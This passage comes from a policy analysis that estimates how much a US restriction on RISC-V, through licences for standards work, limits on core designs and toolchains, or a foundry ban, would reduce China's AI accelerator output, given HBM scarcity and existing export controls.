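### Whether interconnect is a chokepoint

Interconnect does not seem to limit how many accelerators China can make. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's announcement that more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C systems are in use. At full size, they would contain 384,000 chips. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor at July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, including Lenovo, showed a large system.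 Sugon exhibited a cluster meant for 100,000 accelerator cards. These exhibits show that other Chinese companies also have such designs, but they are poor evidence of how well the systems work.

The weak point may be the switch chips that direct the traffic. Patel and colleagues believe that in 2025 TSMC was making these chips for Huawei through shell companies that hid Huawei's involvement, and that Huawei was stockpiling them. If that supply ended, SMIC would have to make them with the same advanced capacity it uses for accelerators, leaving fewer wafers available for accelerators. Whether this would limit accelerator output depends on how much spare capacity SMIC has, and the estimates above suggest it has some.

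Slow interconnects can still waste much of the computing capacity of the chips Huawei does produce, as they reportedly did when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips. They limit the useful work per chip rather than the number of chips. Restricting RISC-V would hardly affect this limit, since Huawei connects its systems with its own protocol, UnifiedBus.

### The projected shift by 2028

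Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a problem for Huawei by 2028 and slow chips to become more of one. To show this, it splits Nvidia's lead in computing output into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the amount of computing power it attaches to each gigabyte. The comparison leaves out smuggled HBM, the stockpile and the 950PR, so it covers only what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM:

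| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total output (the product of the two) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The first factor falls because CXMT and XMC will have more wafers for HBM and better yields. The second rises because Nvidia will mostly be making a much faster chip, Rubin Ultra. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would grow to about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, but that would still be only 1% of Nvidia's output measured by arithmetic, or about 3% measured by memory bandwidth.

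The ninefold figure depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra. Early reports gave 1 terabyte, but because HBM is scarce worldwide, Nvidia has been considering as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. With 1 terabyte and the same speed, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be only about 2.3 times, slightly less than in 2026, and its total lead would be about 25 times. Part of the projected shift therefore comes from Nvidia using memory more sparingly rather than from Huawei's chips falling further behind.

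More memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up. If it could smuggle ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply in 2028, which Epoch AI calls implausible, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In another scenario, China starts 600,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2030, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028.

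Huawei could copy Nvidia and attach more computing power to each gigabyte of memory. That would take more logic silicon for every stack of memory, and SMIC's wafer supply could then become the binding constraint.

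## What a RISC-V restriction would add to existing controls

While memory remains scarce, a restriction on RISC-V would probably change China's output of AI computing power by less than 1%. It would affect a few small accelerator makers, and other companies could use the memory intended for those makers' chips. The lawmakers who asked for a restriction in 2023 were worried about more than accelerators, and their case is stronger as a warning about what Chinese companies might build later.

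### The lawmakers' case

The campaign became public in October 2023, when Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told Reuters that Americans should need an export licence before working with Chinese entities on RISC-V. In the same Reuters report, carried by The Standard, Michael McCaul, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would pursue legislation if BIS did not act. On November 1, members of both parties made the request in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

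*Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023), the press release for a letter from members of the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls Western dominance of chip design intellectual property "a chokepoint". Western companies such as Arm, Intel and AMD own most of the intellectual property that chip designers use, and governments can require a licence before a Chinese company gets some of it. RISC-V offers Chinese designers a way around this chokepoint because its instruction set is free and nobody can refuse it to them.

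The members' second complaint was that Americans help build this workaround. American engineers reportedly do much of RISC-V International's work, and its Chinese members share the results. The letter quotes Ni Guangnan, a leading Chinese academic, who linked RISC-V to "technological self-reliance". It also notes that a new Chinese committee to promote RISC-V includes Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon and the National University of Defense Technology, both on the US Entity List.

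The members proposed requiring a licence for any US person who works with China on RISC-V or another instruction set. They argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already allows this. Commerce could then stop transfers of expertise that it considered dangerous, and licence applications would show officials what American and Chinese companies were doing together.

The case for restricting RISC-V is most persuasive as a precaution. An instruction set becomes more useful as more software supports it, so American work on RISC-V today could give Chinese companies a mature alternative to Arm and x86 in ten years. By then it would be too late to withhold the work. A licence requirement is also milder than a ban, since the Commerce Department could approve harmless projects.

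The letter contains much less evidence about AI chips. Its only example of an AI company is Biren, which was "reportedly working with RISC-V technology", a phrase that could cover anything from a management controller to a matrix engine. The members also cited a report that China accounted for half of the RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. Tech Wire Asia (2023) puts the worldwide total at more than 10 billion, far more than the number of AI accelerators in existence, so China's share mostly reflects its success with small controllers. That success is relevant to other issues in the letter, such as the security of connected devices and critical infrastructure.

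### CSET's reply

CSET answered that the export controls target AI chips, which mostly use instruction sets their designers developed in-house. Huawei and Cambricon, which make the leading Chinese accelerators, both use their own. EVAS Intelligence does build its accelerators on RISC-V, but it is still small.

CSET also doubted that the United States could achieve much by restricting American companies' participation in standards work, the one thing it clearly can control. RISC-V matters so much to China as a route to self-reliance that the work would probably continue without the Americans. Edward Wilford, an analyst at the research company Omdia, similarly told the South China Morning Post, as quoted by Tech Wire Asia, that US companies can stop working with Chinese ones but anyone can get the instruction set from the internet.

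RISC-V is more useful to China now than when CSET wrote, because Alibaba has since unveiled its fast XuanTie C950 core. But the same progress makes a restriction less effective, because Alibaba designed the core itself.

### Rules and bills in December 2026

No US restriction on RISC-V itself is in force in December 2026, and none appears to be pending. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the national security implications of China's work on RISC-V, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US reviews risks of China’s use of RISC-V chip technology* (2024). South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology* reports that the department said it would take care not to harm American companies in international groups that work on the technology. The department does not seem to have published any result.

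Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, raised the subject again in a letter to the head of BIS on September 30, 2025 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). He asked the bureau to consider using its authority over "deemed exports" when American companies contribute to projects that companies on the Entity List help to govern. Under this authority, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Warner also asked for guidance to help American companies decide which open-source bodies to join.

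As Warner himself noted, BIS has historically treated its regulations as not applying to most open-source technology, which poses a legal difficulty for his request. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former Commerce official, told Reuters in 2023 that governments can regulate open discussion of technology, though they do so less often than they regulate physical products. He thought the existing chip rules could help provide a legal framework.

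Congress has concentrated on chips and the machines that make them. None of the semiconductor export-control bills that the Congressional Research Service listed in September 2025 was described as a measure on RISC-V or instruction sets. In July 2026, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three bills that might become part of the annual defence bill. By December 4 their sponsors had the last approval they needed to attach them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

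- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

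None of the three would stop a Chinese company from using RISC-V. BIS could still act without Congress and with little warning, as it did with chip design software in 2025.

### Licences for work on the standard

Requiring a licence for American work on RISC-V standards would affect Chinese companies that want future RISC-V extensions, including EVAS, ESWIN Computing and Alibaba's CPU designers. It would not affect the main computing in Huawei's or Cambricon's accelerators.

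The restriction would slow these companies by delaying shared specifications and the compiler support that follows them. Suppose the departure of American members held up a standard matrix extension for two years. A Chinese company with a chip due in 2027 would probably have to use private matrix instructions anyway. The delay would affect a later generation of its chips, when the company would have to keep maintaining those instructions instead of sharing a standard set with others.

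Chinese companies could finish the extension themselves, either inside RISC-V International or in a fork. They have some experience cooperating. In August 2023, nine Chinese chip companies, including Alibaba's T-Head and VeriSilicon, formed a RISC-V alliance whose members agreed not to sue one another over patents, according to Tech Wire Asia.

Warner's narrower proposal would be easier to avoid. He noted that Chinese companies hold nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board and that two of them, Huawei and Phytium, are on the Entity List. If those two gave up their seats, his proposed condition would no longer apply, and both could keep using everything the organisation publishes.

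Gallagher's wording, by contrast, would require a licence for all engagement with Chinese entities on RISC-V, which would cover sales of core designs, technical support and joint engineering projects as well as committee work.

### Licences for American core designs

A rule on core designs would affect the Chinese customers of American suppliers such as SiFive. ESWIN is the clearest example, and EVAS might be another.

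For companies on the Entity List, the rule would add little, because they already need a licence to receive American technology. These companies include Huawei, Cambricon, Sophgo and Biren, the lawmakers' own example. Listed companies can still use published technology, and a rule on proprietary cores wouldn't change that.

An unlisted customer would lose new cores, bug fixes and help from the supplier's engineers, but it could keep using the files it had or switch suppliers. It might also stockpile core designs before the restriction took effect. The Congressional Research Service warns that Chinese companies can stockpile equipment and chips because BIS takes time to develop controls and may signal that they are coming. Designs would be easier to stockpile than hardware because they are files, and a company needs only one copy of each.

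### Limits on toolchain support

Restrictions on tools would mostly hurt small companies that add their own instructions and pay an American company to support those instructions. Their programmers would wait longer for a good compiler, and until then their chips would run below their potential. The companies could instead hire engineers to extend the public compilers, perhaps with help from AI agents.

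If Washington went further and stopped Americans from improving the public compilers, it would also hurt American companies that use RISC-V in their chips, such as Meta and Nvidia.

Warner's letter expressed concern that leading Chinese companies belong to the PyTorch Foundation. PyTorch matters more to Chinese accelerators than any RISC-V compiler. Huawei, the largest Chinese accelerator maker, has to keep its own software working with PyTorch, so limits on cooperation there would affect it. But PyTorch is public code, so those limits would face the same obstacle as a RISC-V rule.

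### A foundry ban

A ban on making RISC-V chips for Chinese customers could stop an accelerator completely, at least for a while. It would reach companies that use TSMC or another foundry that complies with US rules. Its power would come from the foundry, as a comparison of the same accelerator in different situations shows:

| Accelerator | Effect of a RISC-V foundry ban | Effect of the existing controls |
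|---|---|---|
| RISC-V control core, made by TSMC | Blocks it | TSMC must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip |
| Arm-compatible control core, made by TSMC | None | The same presumption |
| RISC-V control core, made by SMIC | Little, because the US cannot easily enforce it | Equipment controls limit how many SMIC can make |

A designer can move a chip from the first row to the second by replacing its RISC-V control core. The RISC-V restriction would then no longer apply to the chip, but the existing controls still would.

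A RISC-V ban would add to existing controls only for chips that those controls allow, such as slower accelerators and ordinary CPUs. Even for those chips, it would force a redesign rather than end production permanently. It would also be hard to enforce, since Huawei has already used other design companies as fronts to get its Ascend chips made at TSMC.

### The effect on output when memory is scarce

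Suppose a restriction blocked every Chinese accelerator built on RISC-V. As long as HBM is the binding constraint, a simple calculation gives the effect on total output.

Let M be the amount of HBM available to Chinese accelerator makers in a year, and r the share of it that goes into RISC-V chips. Let cR be the computing power of those chips per gigabyte of memory, and cA that of the chips that would replace them. The restriction removes computing power of rM × cR. The freed memory goes into other chips, which adds rM × cA. Output therefore changes by

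rM(cA − cR).

If both kinds of chip provide the same computing power per gigabyte, the result is zero, however large r is. If the replacements provide more, the restriction increases China's output.

Suppose, for illustration, that M is 100 million gigabytes, somewhat more than the HBM in the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Also suppose that RISC-V chips use 1% of this memory and provide 6 H100-equivalents per thousand gigabytes, while the chips that would replace them provide 5, about as much as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Assuming that the RISC-V chips are better makes the restriction look more effective.

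- Before the restriction, the other chips provide 99 million gigabytes' worth, or 495,000 H100-equivalents, and the RISC-V chips provide 6,000. The total is 501,000.
- After the restriction, all 100 million gigabytes go into the other chips, and the total is 500,000.

China loses 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2%. A 10% cut in HBM supply would cost it about 50,000, or 50 times as much. The table varies the assumptions:

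| Change | RISC-V chips' share of HBM | RISC-V chips' H100-equivalents per thousand gigabytes | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-V chips blocked | 1% | 4 | +0.2% |
| RISC-V chips blocked | 1% | 6 | −0.2% |
| RISC-V chips blocked | 4% | 6 | −0.8% |
| RISC-V chips blocked | 4% | 10 | −3.8% |
| RISC-V chips blocked | 22% | 6 | −4.2% |
| HBM supply cut by 10% | 1% | 6 | −10% |

The 4% rows assume that openly RISC-V accelerators supply as much as they plausibly could. The 22% row assumes that every accelerator with an undocumented instruction set depends on RISC-V, which is very unlikely. If RISC-V chips provide 6 H100-equivalents per thousand gigabytes of HBM, they would have to use 56% of China's HBM for blocking them to do as much damage as the 10% cut.

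The formula assumes that the memory moves at once, but another company first has to buy it and have enough logic dies and packaging to use it. SMIC seems to have the spare capacity for a 1% shift. A stack designed for one chip might not fit another, particularly if makers adopt custom HBM. Still, a delay would matter less than a permanent loss. If 1% of the memory lay unused for six months, about 2,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of a year's output, would arrive late, and companies can store the stacks in the meantime.

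When a language model generates text for a few users, memory bandwidth sets the speed, so the difference between chips is also smaller than their rated arithmetic speeds suggest. In this case, moving a memory stack from a RISC-V chip to a Huawei chip would hardly change the number of tokens it helps to produce.

Cutting Huawei's HBM supply by 10% in 2026 would require Chinese production to fall by more than a third, because much of Huawei's memory that year comes from its foreign stockpile. Once the stockpile is gone, a drop in the yield of Chinese HBM from 25% to 22.5% would be enough. The United States has some influence over that yield. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that CXMT, China's main hope for HBM, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act's limits on servicing could also affect yield, depending on which factories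 and machines they cover.

### Accelerators without HBM

Stream Computing's P920 uses ordinary DDR memory, and EVAS has not made clear what memory Epoch uses. Blocking chips that don't use HBM frees no HBM for anyone else, so the formula doesn't apply to them. China could lose at most the combined computing power of the blocked chips.

Sales of 16,000 such cards a year would be about 1% of what Chinese makers supplied in 2025. At the P920's speed, about 13% of an H100's, those cards would provide about 2,100 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to produce in 2026. At the Ascend 950PR's speed, they would provide 8,000, or 0.9%. The loss from a restriction would be smaller, because other companies could use some of the freed wafers and ordinary memory.

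Imports could easily make up the difference. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated arithmetic performance as the H100, so 2,100 H200s would replace all the cards in the slower example. According to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, but a US decision about one moderately sized order could still outweigh the whole effect of a RISC-V restriction.

### If memory stops being the limit

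These estimates depend on memory being scarce, which Epoch AI expects through 2028. If logic wafers became the binding constraint, the formula would use wafers instead of gigabytes, and the effect would still depend on the difference between the blocked chips and their replacements.

If good design teams are instead the scarcest input, other companies could not simply make more chips, and China would lose most of what the blocked companies produced. If those companies accounted for 1% of output, the loss would be up to 1% until they redesigned their products.

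A milder restriction would leave the chips on sale but make them worse. If RISC-V chips supplied 4% of output and a poorer control core reduced each chip's throughput by 2.4%, the national loss would be about 0.1%. The loss would reach several percent only if RISC-V became far more common. If it reached 30% of Chinese output, and the absence of American engineers led to weaker compilers that slowed those chips by 10%, China would lose 3%.

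This scenario is the best argument for acting early, and it is not far-fetched given how much money EVAS has raised. But if 30% of the industry's accelerators used RISC-V, many more Chinese engineers would also be working on RISC-V compilers. The companies could share that work in a fork, so a lasting 10% penalty seems too high.

### If the United States controls CPUs

CSET identified a different scenario in which RISC-V could weaken US controls. BIS did not intend to ever raise its performance threshold, but ordinary processors get faster every year. The CPUs in phones and computers might eventually cross the threshold and need a licence for export to China. Chinese companies would then want to design their own CPUs, and RISC-V would help them do so.

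BIS has since relaxed its policy without changing the threshold. It reviews the H200 case by case, which makes automatic refusals for much weaker CPUs look less likely. But CPUs are gaining matrix engines, which could bring them to the threshold sooner.

If Washington stopped CPU exports to China, RISC-V would become much more valuable to Chinese server makers, and so would the right to work with Americans on it. With a RISC-V restriction, they would still have the ratified specification, China's own RISC-V cores and the CPUs that Huawei, Hygon and Loongson already sell. Their hardest problem would be manufacturing enough CPUs, and the restriction would not make that harder.

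### If Chinese companies lose Arm too

Arm is the obvious replacement for a small RISC-V control core, so cutting off both would do more damage than cutting off either one alone. How much more depends on the form of the RISC-V restriction. If the United States banned only standards work, a company that lost Arm could still use ratified RISC-V, and the loss of Arm would give it a stronger reason to do so.

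If foundries were barred from making RISC-V chips, a company using RISC-V would need a private instruction set, which a start-up might find too expensive. Huawei would be in a better position because its accelerators already have one.

The effect would be greater on server CPUs than on accelerators. A company without its own architecture would have to buy from Huawei, Hygon or Loongson, or have its RISC-V chips made at SMIC. This combination is the strongest reason to think a restriction could hurt, but it would require cooperation from Britain over Arm and from foreign foundries.

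### If small companies depend on foreign cores

A ban on core designs could badly hurt a start-up with one product. Suppose it plans to sell 16,000 accelerators a year and loses its core supplier halfway through the design. If finding, connecting and testing another core takes nine months, 12,000 cards arrive late, or about 0.7% of the cards Chinese makers supplied in 2025. A company with little money might not survive the delay, in which case those cards would never arrive.

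Such companies can reduce the risk now by choosing a Chinese core or designing their own. Omdia's Wilford estimated in 2023 that Chinese firms made up 60% to 80% of the start-ups using RISC-V, so Chinese core suppliers have many potential customers at home. A US rule would push more Chinese firms towards those suppliers, and SiFive and its American competitors would lose that business.

### American influence over the standard

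A ban on American participation would give Chinese companies more control over RISC-V, increasing the influence on its board that Warner worries about. For example, if Chinese companies held nine seats on a 20-seat board and three American members left without being replaced, the Chinese companies would have a majority, with nine of 17 votes.

CSET cites the precedent of the 2019 export controls on Huawei, which forced American companies out of important telecoms standards bodies. BIS later issued an exception for standards work and then widened it. A RISC-V restriction would run counter to that exception, and CSET expects it to weaken American leadership in other standards as well.

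A restriction could also drive away the companies that Washington wants to help. CSET thinks that start-ups might move abroad or incorporate there from the beginning, and that larger companies might go back to closed instruction sets that suit them less well. Jack Kang, a vice-president at SiFive, told Reuters that a restriction would be "like banning us from working on the internet". SiFive sells RISC-V cores and would be among the first to lose money, which gives Kang a reason to oppose a restriction but is also evidence that one would cost American industry money.

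CSET would rather have the government support American companies that adopt RISC-V and take part in its standards work. The lawmakers' letter includes a related idea, an ecosystem in which the United States and its allies could collaborate on open-source technology without benefiting China. Those partners could keep their core designs and unpublished tools to themselves, but not an open standard, because Chinese companies can read whatever they publish.
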